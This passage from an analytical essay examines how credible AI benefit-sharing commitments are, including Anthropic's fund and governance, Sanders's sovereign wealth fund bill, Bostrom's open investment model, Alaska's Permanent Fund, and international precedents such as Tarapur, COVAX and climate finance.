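| Further shares for the fund | Up to 2% at each threshold | Nothing yet | Anthropic's board |
| The founders' pledges | About 8% of the company | About $112 billion | Each founder |

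The founders' pledges are the largest sum in the table and also the easiest to withdraw. 日本時事新聞 reports that the prospectus describes them as voluntary, revocable and not legally binding. The founders choose when to give, how much and to whom.

Anthropic had to be candid about how firm the pledges were because investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus. The people who might receive the money have no similar right to an honest description.

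The pledges have also become much more expensive to keep. In January Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that each founder was worth about $3.7 billion, which would make each pledge about $3 billion. At the flotation price, each is about $16 billion. The larger gift may be just as easy for a generous founder, who would keep about $4 billion instead of $700 million. But only the founders' goodwill and reputation hold them to their pledges.

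The founders could at least keep their pledge without giving up power. Their majority of the general vote comes from a separate share, so a founder could give away 98% of their stock and keep the same voting power, as Lichtenberg notes. This makes the pledge more believable, because it removes one reason to break it. The arrangement also means even a gift of more than $100 billion would give the recipients no decision rights over the AI.

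The employees' programme is more established. Anthropic matches the shares that employees pledge to charity by issuing new non-voting shares, and about half of its staff take part. According to 日本時事新聞, the programme cost Anthropic $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about 6% of its operating expenses. Anthropic issued about 59 million matching shares over the year, worth nearly $5 billion at the flotation price.

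### Who could make Anthropic keep its word

If Anthropic's leaders lost interest in the fund, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust would be the people most likely to intervene. A single share lets the trustees elect and remove four directors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested and the trust's purpose as helping Anthropic balance profit with its public mission.

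The trust's history is fairly encouraging. When Anthropic set it up, the trustees could choose only one of five directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that their share would rise in stages to a majority as time passed or the company raised more money. Zinner reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026. Anthropic therefore gave up formal control of its board roughly as it had announced, even though the company had become far more valuable by then.

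The trustees did not use all of that power immediately. In October, one of their four board seats was empty, so only three of the six directors were trust appointees. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive could break a tie under the charter then in force.

Even with a full board, the trustees can't order the fund to pay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's filing denies them any authority over strategy or daily management. They would have to advise the directors and, if that failed, replace them. Removing the directors of a very large company over a late payment to outsiders would be drastic, so the threat of removal is probably more useful against a plan to cancel the fund than against years of small delays.

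The founders and employees can also limit what the trustees do. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026) explains that a board committee can refuse the trustees' choice for one of the four directors they appoint and send the decision to an employee vote. The committee can do the same if the trustees try to remove that director without alleging misconduct. If the founders' three directors won that director over, they would have a majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

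This arrangement has some advantages for recipients. Employees who joined Anthropic because of its mission might defend that mission against trustees who had lost interest in it. But employees also own shares, and their power depends on the company still needing many of them.

The founders' share is newer than the trust. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the share before the IPO. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, notes that any four founders control the share because they decide by majority. If they can't agree, its votes follow those of the other shareholders. Lichtenberg adds that the share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share never expires.

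In the long run, much depends on who the trustees are. They serve one-year terms that can continue indefinitely, and Zinner reports that the existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote. This protects them from a chief executive who wants friendlier trustees, but it also means that nobody outside the group could easily replace them if their aims changed. Shah is one of the fund's managers, which could help recipients because he would want the fund to have money, but it makes the trust a less independent judge of how the fund spends it.

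A lawsuit is unlikely to help the recipients either. The trust agreement is not public, but in 2023 the lawyers who had worked on it wrote that the company, and groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, could sue to enforce it, which leaves out everyone the trust exists to protect.

At OpenAI, one charity holds both the money and the power to appoint directors, and an attorney general can take it to court. Anthropic splits these between a trust with power over the board and a fund that holds the money. OpenAI's design gives the public a better legal position, while Anthropic's has trustees who don't also sit on the company's board, and a recipient would be better off with both advantages.

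### A voluntary commitment that Anthropic revised

A company can revise a promise that nobody else can enforce, as Anthropic has done. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. It also said that a single company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest protections without help from governments and the rest of the industry. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the October filing, where Anthropic treats slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do.

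These reasons may well be right. They also fit the pattern Kydland and Prescott described, in which a well-meaning decision-maker drops an earlier plan because another choice now looks better. The original commitment was meant for a time when stopping would require sacrifice. By 2026 that time seemed much closer, and Anthropic's leaders concluded that stopping alone would not help.

A company could make a similar argument against sharing profits, warning that a less generous rival would win the race and the public would get nothing from either company. The argument is weaker against giving away shares than against a pause, because moving non-voting shares into a fund doesn't slow research. It would be stronger once the fund began selling those shares in large amounts, since Anthropic might want to raise money from the same investors.

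The February change also shows why it is useful to ask in advance who can alter a promise. The policy's terms allowed Anthropic's board to revise it after consulting the trust. Outsiders could criticise the decision and employees could resign over it, but neither could vote on it.

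## Handing over shares and other assets in advance

A holder can also give recipients ownership of shares or other assets before the power shift, so they don't have to wait for anyone to keep a promise. If the holder later loses interest in the recipients, it has to take the assets back to withdraw the benefit, and people in the laboratory games seemed to dislike taking more than they enjoyed giving.

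Shares let a company hand over value in advance while it is still short of cash. In the repeated game, the holder's income rises from 100 a year to 1,000, and the recipients can count on only 61 of a promise worth 414. Making up the missing 353 in cash would take three and a half years of the holder's early income. Giving the recipients 10% of the holder's shares would require no cash, because shares are a claim on later profits.

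Those profits still have to reach the shareholders, though, and a court has to be willing and able to uphold their claim.

### Four offers from 2026

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which would make AI companies give the US Treasury enough new shares for it to hold 50% of every class of their stock. It covers companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales from AI services, data centres, chips or advanced robots. The shares would go into a *sovereign wealth fund*, a state-owned investment fund. Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000.

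This plan goes beyond benefit-sharing, because the shares would carry decision rights. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and fill as many board seats as they allowed. The president would choose the commissioners from congressional leaders' lists, and the Senate would confirm them. Shareholders could not sue the commission's directors for putting public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit.

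In a June survey described by Fortune (2026), about seven in ten Americans supported transferring half the companies' stock. But Roll Call (2026) judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In August BillTrack50 (2026), a site that tracks legislation, listed one sponsor and no action since the day the bill was introduced, when it went to the Senate Finance Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

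OpenAI has discussed something much smaller. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), it held very preliminary conversations about giving the US government 5% of the company, a deal that would probably need an act of Congress. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon 2026) describes Sam Altman's idea as 5% from each leading AI company. A week later, Altman said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies" (Smillie 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*).

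If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth about $50 billion, or roughly $150 for each American. If the stake paid out 5% of its value each year, each person would get about $7 a year. Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026) notes that Altman's earlier suggestions for public equity didn't include the board positions that Sanders wants.

OpenAI had also proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April. As Pollard and Grantham-Philips describe it, the fund would invest in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people, including those who own no shares now. Someone would still have to decide where the fund's initial money would come from.

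Elon Musk pledged one SpaceX share to every child in America one day after Anthropic announced its own fund. He had replied to Anthropic, recommending "giving the shares directly to the public". Berkowitz (2026), in *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America*, reports that Musk didn't say whether the pledge was limited to citizens, or whether it covered everyone under 18. Musk owns billions of SpaceX shares, so he could easily outvote all the children together if their shares carried one vote each.

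| Offer | Size | Who would hold the asset | Votes | Status in December 2026 | Who it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half of each large AI company, about $7 trillion in all | A fund in the US Treasury | Yes, with board seats | No known progress since June | People outside the United States |
| OpenAI stake | 5% of OpenAI, perhaps 5% of its rivals too | The US government, or accounts for American households | Not settled | No agreed deal | People outside the United States |
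| Public Wealth Fund | Not settled | A public fund | Not settled | A company's proposal | Anyone who isn't a US citizen |
| Musk's pledge | One share per child in October, about $10.7 billion in all; two per child by late November, according to Reuters | The children | Musk hasn't said | A public promise | Adults, and children in other countries |

None of these assets had changed hands by December 2026. Musk's pledge needs no new law, but American courts don't usually enforce a promise to make a gift, so the children can't demand their shares.

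A public stake also changes the government's incentives. Axios points out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in any decision about holding back one of the company's models. Zuckerman (2026) worries in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that a fund could protect AI companies from regulation and competition. But a government that owned shares would also have its own reason to stop a company from hiding profits, so the stake would probably make it better at protecting the public's money but less likely to protect its other interests.

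### Bostrom's case for open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom (2025) suggests that ordinary companies should develop AGI and that people and governments all over the world should be able to buy their shares. Each company's home government would still regulate it and could block unsafe products, but would promise not to nationalise it, impose special punitive taxes on it, or force foreigners to sell their shares.

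If the United States nationalised AGI, 95.8% of the world's people would own none of it. The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Bostrom estimates it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's share ownership today and 0.96 for an American project in which every American had an equal stake.

Both numbers are close to the maximum, and the world's poorest people would own almost nothing either way. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for them. Someone would have to pay for those shares. If the company's value rose tenfold, a family in Lagos that had invested $100 would have $1,000, while a family that had invested $10,000 would have $100,000. If investors already expect enormous profits,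 the share price will already reflect that. Open investment therefore works more like insurance for people with savings than like a gift.

He argues for relying on shares because people have had a long time to build and test the laws and habits that protect property. A new institution for AGI would have no such record. Wide ownership would also give powerful people a personal reason to defend the company. A senator or a pension fund manager with a large stake would oppose a seizure, and small foreign shareholders would benefit without having to organise themselves.

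That protection is much weaker against a government that cancels only foreigners' shares than against one that wants to take the whole company, because domestic owners would lose nothing directly and might even gain. Governments do treat foreign owners differently. In 2024 the US Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. They had serious reasons in both cases, as would a government about to gain a decisive military technology.

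Bostrom takes this danger seriously. He expects AGI companies to be more vulnerable to seizure than weapons makers, which have protected themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading their factories across important political districts. An AGI company might have gigantic profits and few employees, and voters might blame it for their lost jobs. So he suggests several further safeguards:

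- Governments could put their promises to investors into laws and treaties.
- The company could keep some of its intellectual property in overseas holding companies.
- It could place data centres in several countries, which could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its word.

Each safeguard makes a seizure less profitable or more embarrassing. The overseas data centres seem the most useful of the three, because they give another country something it can physically hold. Bostrom isn't very confident in the whole model and offers it as an option to compare with others. He also doubts that it would persuade America's rivals to give up their own AI programmes today.

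### How shareholders can lose out

A company can dilute existing shareholders by issuing new shares, which reduces the percentage each of them owns. Suppose recipients own 5 million of a company's 100 million shares, or 5%. At $1,000 a share, their stake is worth $5 billion.

| What the company does | Recipients' stake | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Issues nothing | 5% | $5 billion |
| Sells 25 million new shares at the full price | 4% | $5 billion |
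| Sells 25 million to insiders at half price | 4% | $4.5 billion |
| Gives 25 million to insiders | 4% | $4 billion |
| Gives 100 million to the government, as in Sanders's bill | 2.5% | $2.5 billion |

When the company issues new shares, the recipients' percentage shrinks, but they lose value only if someone gets those shares for less than they are worth. If the company sells the new shares at full price, the money it receives makes up for the smaller percentage.

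With AI, even the market price can be too low. Suppose insiders know that a new system has made the company worth ten times its market value. If they buy 25 million new shares at the market price of $1,000, the recipients end up with 4% of $1,025 billion, or $41 billion, instead of the $50 billion their 5% would have been worth. Rules against insider trading forbid such purchases, but to use those rules the recipients would have to find out what the insiders knew.

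Sanders's bill would keep its fund's stake at half by requiring a company to issue the fund one new share for every share it issued to anyone else. Other shareholders would bear the cost, including any foreigners who had followed Bostrom's advice.

**Withheld dividends.** A share doesn't entitle its owner to any particular payment, and technology companies usually prefer to reinvest their profits. In the blog post *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) points out that a 5% yearly payout is about ten times what technology shares typically pay in cash. If the companies in Sanders's fund paid 0.5%, the fund would receive $35 billion a year, or about $100 per American instead of $1,000.

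The fund could sell shares to raise the rest, though the bill prohibits payouts that would require it to. Cameron argues that the government therefore can't both use its shares to steer the companies and spend the shares' value. This is a little too strong, because a fund with half the board seats could push for larger dividends and keep its votes. But the companies would then have less to spend on growth, and if they grew less as a result, the fund's half would be worth less.

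Small shareholders have no such influence. Courts sometimes step in for them. In 1919, Michigan's Supreme Court made the Ford Motor Company pay out about $19 million after the Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends so that he could expand the business. Judges rarely order such payments, and it helped that the brothers were rich enough to sue.

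A shareholder who needs money can sell instead of waiting for a dividend. But the buyer has to believe that the company will eventually pay whoever holds the share. If buyers think there is a 40% chance that insiders will one day keep everything, they will pay only about 60% of what the share would otherwise be worth. Selling therefore doesn't avoid the commitment problem, because doubt about the company's promise lowers the price even before anyone breaks it.

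**Profits in another company.** As with a windfall clause, the people in charge can move the valuable part of the business to a company in which the recipients own nothing. Ford also came close to doing this. Early in 1919 he let it be known that he would start a new company to build a cheaper car. The other shareholders faced owning part of a company without Henry Ford, and by summer he had bought all of them out for about $106 million. An AI company's founders could similarly license its best model, on generous terms, to a firm they owned.

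Courts look closely at deals like that if a shareholder sues, but the law can change in the insiders' favour. In 2025 Delaware made it easier for companies to protect deals with their controlling owners from lawsuits. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, began to let listed companies set a minimum stake, which can be as high as 3% of the stock, for shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf, and a child with a share or two would fall short of it.

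**Special taxes.** A government can leave the shares alone and tax the profits. This might be right, since the tax could help far more people than the shareholders. But foreign shareholders would lose the money to another country's government. The United States already withholds 30% of most dividends its companies pay to foreigners, unless a treaty sets a lower rate. If Congress also taxed AI profits at 80%, a foreign shareholder due $100 before either tax would get $14.

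**Expropriation.** Finally, a government can take the shares or the company itself. Sanders's bill would take shares in AI companies, though its supporters would say the public is collecting payment for the books, code and conversations used to train the companies' models. A judge would probably have to decide whether this was a tax or an unlawful taking of property. Companies would also find it harder to avoid the bill by moving abroad, because it would still treat many of them as American if their old shareholders kept most of the stock.

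All of these dangers get worse if whoever controls the AI can ignore the courts. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build superintelligence might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise its own army and disarm every other military power. It calls this speculative but plausible. Shareholders in such a project would be in much the same position as people who had only a promise, because the project could choose whether to honour its share register.

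### Alaska's Permanent Fund

Alaska has paid its residents from a public fund since 1982. This is a fairly easy test of public ownership, because no company or foreign power controlled the residents' access to their money.

In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and minerals into the Permanent Fund. The constitution lets the state invest this principal but not spend it. The legislature can spend the income from the investments, and a state law set out how much of it should go to residents. The state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21% of the total, and sets aside half of that for dividends. Anyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year and intends to stay can usually claim an equal share.

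Alaska followed its dividend formula for more than thirty years. Then the price of oil collapsed, leaving the state with a budget deficit of several billion dollars. In 2016 the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed roughly half of it. Each resident got $1,022 instead of about $2,050.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, arguing that the law already directed the money to the dividend every year, so the governor had nothing to veto. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). The state constitution generally forbids lawmakers from reserving revenue for one purpose in advance. The court held that voters had made an exception in 1976 for money going into the fund, but not for the income coming out. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend each year, like spending on schools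 or roads, and the governor can veto it.

Alaskans still owned the fund together. The vetoed money stayed in it, and some could later pay for services they used. But shared ownership did not give any one Alaskan a right to a payment, and voting gave them less control than they might have expected. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83% had opposed spending the fund's income on government. In 2018 Alaskans elected Mike Dunleavy governor after he promised to restore the full dividend, but the legislature still approved less than the formula would have given.

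Since then the dividend has depended on each year's politics. According to the findings in Sanders's bill, it was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. (The 2022 figure included a one-off payment to help with energy costs.)

The bill mentions Alaska as a model and shares its weak point. It authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, but Congress would have to pass a law to release the money. Congress could also spend all of the money on health care or housing and send out no cheques. Spending on hospitals may well be a better use of the money, but it would break the promise to anyone who gave up a wage or a vote in return for $1,000 a year.

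A stronger design would put the payment itself in the constitution, or give shares to people individually, as Musk says he will. A governor can't veto a share that is already in a child's account. But individual owners can sell too early. When Russia privatised its state companies in the early 1990s, it gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares. Many people sold their vouchers for very little, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. A twenty-year ban on selling would prevent that, but it would also keep people from selling before a power shift.

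### Assets that depend least on the holder

Recipients can reduce their dependence on an AI company by selling its shares and buying other assets. Norway's fund does something similar with oil money, which it invests in thousands of companies around the world. Zuckerman puts the fund at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per Norwegian. A fund that exchanged its AI shares for a similar mix of investments would no longer rely on the decisions of one AI company's board, but it would give up much of the windfall. If a few AI companies took most of the world's profits, the companies the fund had invested in instead might lose profits to them.

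Cash that people have already spent is the safest advance transfer. Once a country has used the money to build a clinic or train nurses, the holder can't cancel the payment, and the country doesn't need a court to uphold it. The holder would have to attack the country or bribe its government to take the clinic away. But the clinic's benefits don't grow with AI profits, and it will still need money for medicines and wages next year.

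A factory keeps producing for longer, so it comes closer to replacing an income. The recipient still needs electricity, spare parts and customers, and perhaps software from the holder. The factory can also lose its value without anyone interfering with it, for example if automated factories elsewhere start making the same goods for a tenth of the price.

Computing hardware located in the recipient country may keep its value better, since AI would make computing power more useful. A country with its own data centre could run openly available models even if every foreign company cut it off. It would need enough electricity and engineers, and it would have to replace the chips as they wore out or became outdated. Very few companies can make the replacements. The country would also want to know whether the manufacturer could restrict the chips remotely.

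A data centre that a foreign company merely operates on the country's land gives less protection. The government could seize the building, as Bostrom suggests, but the company could delete or lock its models first. A data centre large enough to train a leading model would count as sharing power, so the holder might refuse to provide one.

Of these assets, the family in Lagos could directly own only the cash and perhaps a few shares. A clinic, factory or data centre nearby would probably belong to the Nigerian government or a company, so the family would depend on its owner to keep it running and share what it produced.

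## Benefit-sharing promises between states

A government might get a clinic or a data centre for its people by making a deal with another government. In the usual proposal, the few countries that lead in AI keep control of it. Other countries accept limits on the AI they build and receive money, access to AI or protection in return.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that people have proposed a growing number of international agreements to reduce AI's dangers. The promises to share benefits in such agreements can be very vague. In the draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which would limit the computing power used for advanced AI, each country promises to "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to spread AI's benefits around the world. The article containing this promise gives no amount or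 date. The next article is much more exact and requires countries to join a hotline and report dangerous AI development.

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) gives a fuller version of the exchange. Its name recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered peaceful uses of nuclear technology alongside controls on nuclear weapons.

Members of the agreement would hold the most advanced AI within their borders to common safety standards. Those that stood to gain most from AI would help spread its benefits, especially to members in the Global South. All members would together keep advanced chips and large amounts of cloud computing from countries outside the agreement. The shared benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the controls on chips would stop outsiders from undercutting them.

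The plan relies on the leverage of the United States and its democratic allies, which in 2024 contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Recipients could choose from subsidised access to AI models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to shape these commitments from the start, and accepts that earlier programmes, such as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, have disappointed some recipients.

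The plan's guarantees are inspections by an international body, members' reviews of one another, and pressure from the most influential members. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would end its access to advanced chips and AI systems.

This penalty threatens recipients much more than holders. The United States could cut off Kenya, which could hardly do the same in return. Taiwan and the Netherlands could do serious damage, because American AI companies need Taiwanese factories and Dutch chipmaking machines, but they would have to confront their main protector over money owed to another country.

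O'Keefe also worries that a country could undermine the whole agreement by leaving it and keeping the chips and model weights it had received. He therefore wants benefits that empower recipients only while they stay in the agreement. The easiest way to do that is to offer benefits the holder can withdraw, but this leaves recipients exposed if the holder defects. He says that solving both problems at once may be crucial to the plan, and doesn't claim to have done it. He also expects trouble with funding, and with governments that are lenient with their own AI companies or develop AI themselves.

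A later proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would let countries import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. The chips are the main benefit, and a country would at least keep the ones it had already imported if the deal collapsed.

### The Oxford framework

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) starts from the needs of the "Global Majority", roughly the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Its three pillars are redistributing AI's economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what a country needs before it can use AI.

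The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) suggested mechanisms for a summit that India was to host in February 2026. One was a shared public infrastructure of AI models and multilingual data, with a first hub on India's supercomputers. Another was a patent pool, in which owners license their patents together on agreed terms. Such pools have helped poorer countries get life-saving medicines.

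The post called for signatories to use the summit's final declaration to commit to openly released models. It proposed no penalty for a government that signed and then did nothing. A recipient country's protection comes from the kind of benefit, since nobody can take back an openly released model that the country has already downloaded.

Both plans therefore need a reason for the strongest country to keep sharing AI's benefits. A country might accept an openly released model as compensation for light safety rules, but it would probably want a better guarantee before giving up an advanced AI programme of its own.

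### How a state could make its promise believable

Justen's 2024 proposals for the United States include several ways to make benefit-sharing promises more credible. One is to build a record of keeping promises. The United States could promise small benefits now and deliver them, which would give other countries some evidence to judge it by when the stakes are higher. Backing away from promises in unrelated areas, such as its promise to defend its NATO allies, could damage that record.

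Inspections are most useful for benefits that are hard to see. An international body could check whether a country was getting the model it had been promised, and the parties could also inspect one another. But inspectors can only report a breach, so someone else has to penalize the country that broke its promise.

A deal can also proceed in small, reversible steps. In Justen's example, China halts part of its AI programme without dismantling it, so that China can restart that part if the United States breaks its word. Suppose a country agrees to give up something it values at 100 in return for something it values at 120. It could lose 100 if it gives up everything first, but it can lose at most 10 if it gives up 10 at a time and gets 12 after each step.

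Small steps work less well if both sides know which step is the last. The holder then has little reason to make the final payment. Expecting this, the recipient may refuse the final concession, which gives the holder less reason to make the payment before that. A halted programme also becomes harder to restart as engineers leave and chips age, so after two years China's threat to restart might no longer worry anyone.

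Justen also suggests formal treaties for the most important commitments. Ratification is slow and public, so it shows that a promise has support beyond one president. A treaty's legal protection is limited, because American courts follow a later act of Congress that clearly conflicts with it. The other country could still complain of a breach of international law, but the International Court of Justice can hear the case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

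Finally, the parties could agree on penalties in advance, such as sanctions or the loss of assets placed in escrow. In the repeated game, this raises L, the yearly loss that outsiders impose after a breach. But sanctions raise L only if other countries are willing to impose them when a breach occurs, perhaps on their largest trading partner.

Justen concedes that all these tools may fail against a country with a decisive lead in AI, a problem he calls formidable and does not resolve.

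Generous offers could also backfire before anyone had such a lead. Justen notes that if governments expect the United States to reward countries for slowing down, some may speed up first so that they can demand more in return.

### How a benefit can become a threat

Dennis and colleagues warn that whoever controls a benefit could threaten to withdraw it to get something else from the recipients.

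Suppose a country's hospitals and tax offices come to rely on a foreign AI system that is worth $2 billion a year more to the country than the next best option, and switching would take three years. A sudden cut-off would cost the country about $6 billion. The state that controls the system could therefore demand a policy change that would cost the country $5 billion, and the country would be better off agreeing. The country would not face this threat if it had never accepted the system, and the threat gets stronger as the country uses the system for more things.

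A state that holds AI technology could create the shortage it later offers to relieve. Dennis and colleagues describe a state that puts new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then eases them in return for agreements that mainly protect its own lead. The recipient appears to gain from the deal but may be worse off than it would have been without the controls.

The United States has already reversed controls on AI chips within months. In January 2025, at the end of its term, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups with different access to advanced AI chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, just before it was due to take effect. Many countries had complained about it, and some were glad to see it go, but any government that had planned around its place in the scheme had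 to revise its plans.

Safety conditions can be hard to tell apart from coercion. A state that holds a dangerous technology has good reason to attach conditions to sharing it, and monitoring equipment inside shared chips might reveal that someone was building a weapon. The same equipment would let the holder see what the recipient was doing and perhaps stop it. Dennis and colleagues compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons accepted limits that improved everyone's security but left a lasting inequality that they increasingly resent.

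A recipient can partly protect itself by keeping an alternative, such as a weaker model that it runs on its own computers. In the example, if the country could switch in three months rather than three years, a cut-off would cost it only about $500 million.

### Nuclear fuel for Tarapur

States have exchanged benefits for restraint before. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for thirty years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay. India promised to use only American fuel there and to let inspectors check that none of it went into weapons.

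In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a different reactor. Congress responded in 1978 with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. After a grace period, the act stopped exports of reactor fuel to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspection. India refused to do so, objecting that the 1963 agreement contained no such condition and that the United States could not add one on its own.

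No court could settle the matter. President Carter approved two more fuel shipments in 1980, against the advice of the American nuclear regulator. The House of Representatives voted to block them, but the Senate allowed them by two votes. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would take over the supply, and French fuel supplied the plant for about another decade.

India had some leverage because, if the United States stopped deliveries, India could argue that it was also free of its own promises, including those on inspections and on the plutonium in Tarapur's used fuel. The United States therefore had a reason to find another supplier even after its own law had made the original promise nearly impossible to keep. India got fuel, often after long delays, but its supply depended on American politics after the first fifteen years of what was meant to be a thirty-year promise.

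This mostly reflected a change in American aims rather than a shift in power. The United States was hardly more able to ignore India in 1978 than in 1963, but it cared far more about the spread of nuclear weapons. Many Americans also thought India had broken the spirit of the deal first. Something similar could easily happen if a recipient used AI's benefits in a way that frightened the holder.

### Covid vaccines through COVAX

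In 2020 the World Health Organization and two other health organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX to buy Covid-19 vaccines for many countries at once, including those that could not pay. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half of that, reaching its first billion in mid-January 2022. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion.

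COVAX had contracts with vaccine makers but could not enforce them against governments. It expected much of its early supply to come from one company, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the Indian government held back exports, and deliveries to COVAX did not resume until late November. Rich countries had meanwhile bought large amounts directly from manufacturers, in many cases enough for several doses per person.

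Donations filled part of the gap, but some doses arrived with only weeks left before they expired. In December 2021 Nigeria destroyed more than a million expired doses at a dump in Abuja, though they still counted as delivered.

The Indian government's decision is easy to understand, since its own people were dying. The same pressure makes the case worrying for benefit-sharing, because the promise had to be kept when everyone most wanted what had been promised, and each government put its own citizens first.

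### The $100 billion climate pledge

At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, rich countries set themselves a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and cope with climate change. By the OECD's count, they raised $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022. They therefore met the goal two years late, after falling short by a total of about $27 billion in 2020 and 2021.

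No one could force rich countries to meet their climate finance pledge. They had set a collective goal without deciding how much each country owed, so every government could blame the others for the shortfall. The pledge also didn't define what counted towards it. In 2022, more than two-thirds of the public money was loans, which recipients have to repay. Oxfam, which counts only the real financial help in each loan, valued that year's finance at no more than $35 billion.

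Inflation made the promise smaller too. By American consumer prices, $115.9 billion in 2022 was worth about $85 billion in 2009 money.

Still, rich countries raised a great deal of money under a climate pledge that was not legally enforceable. Annual reports on the total raised kept the shortfall in the news, and developing countries brought it up at every climate summit. In 2024 governments agreed on a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, again without setting how much each country would contribute.

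### Contracts signed before a flu pandemic

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a dangerous bird flu virus with WHO laboratories. Companies abroad were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesia expected it could not afford. Other countries needed the samples to track the virus, so they had a reason to negotiate.

Four years later, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries share flu viruses that might cause a pandemic, and companies that want the samples sign contracts with WHO beforehand. A vaccine maker chooses from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, or reserving that share for WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use WHO's flu laboratories also pay yearly contributions, set at $28 million in total.

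Most of that yearly money has arrived. The vaccine commitments matter far more, but they apply only in a flu pandemic, and there hasn't been one since the framework began. Like a windfall clause, the contracts bind companies before anyone knows which ones will have to contribute. WHO can take a company to arbitration, but its contracts don't stop the company's government from blocking vaccine exports, as India did with COVAX.

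WHO's members tried to extend the idea to other diseases in the pandemic agreement they adopted in May 2025. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as they produced them, with at least half of that 20% donated. But governments couldn't agree on the rules for sharing virus samples and benefits, and left them to an annex that negotiators were supposed to finish by May 2026. No country can sign the agreement until the members adopt the annex. The United States, home to some of the world's largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026.

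### What went with delivery

| Promise | Did it fix what each giver owed? | What recipients could withhold | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel for Tarapur | Yes | Inspections and control over used fuel | Fuel kept coming, later from France |
| COVAX | Only for manufacturers | Very little | Less than half arrived by the deadline |
| Climate finance | No | Some support for climate agreements | Two years late, and mostly loans |
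| Flu framework | Yes | Virus samples | Yearly money mostly arrived, vaccines never fell due |

The two better-kept promises specified who owed what, and their recipients had something the other side wanted. Having another possible supplier also seems to help. France could supply uranium in place of the United States, but nobody could quickly replace the Serum Institute's vaccines.

Signing contracts early was not enough to guarantee deliveries. COVAX also had contracts before the vaccines existed, but a government that had not signed them could stop the deliveries.

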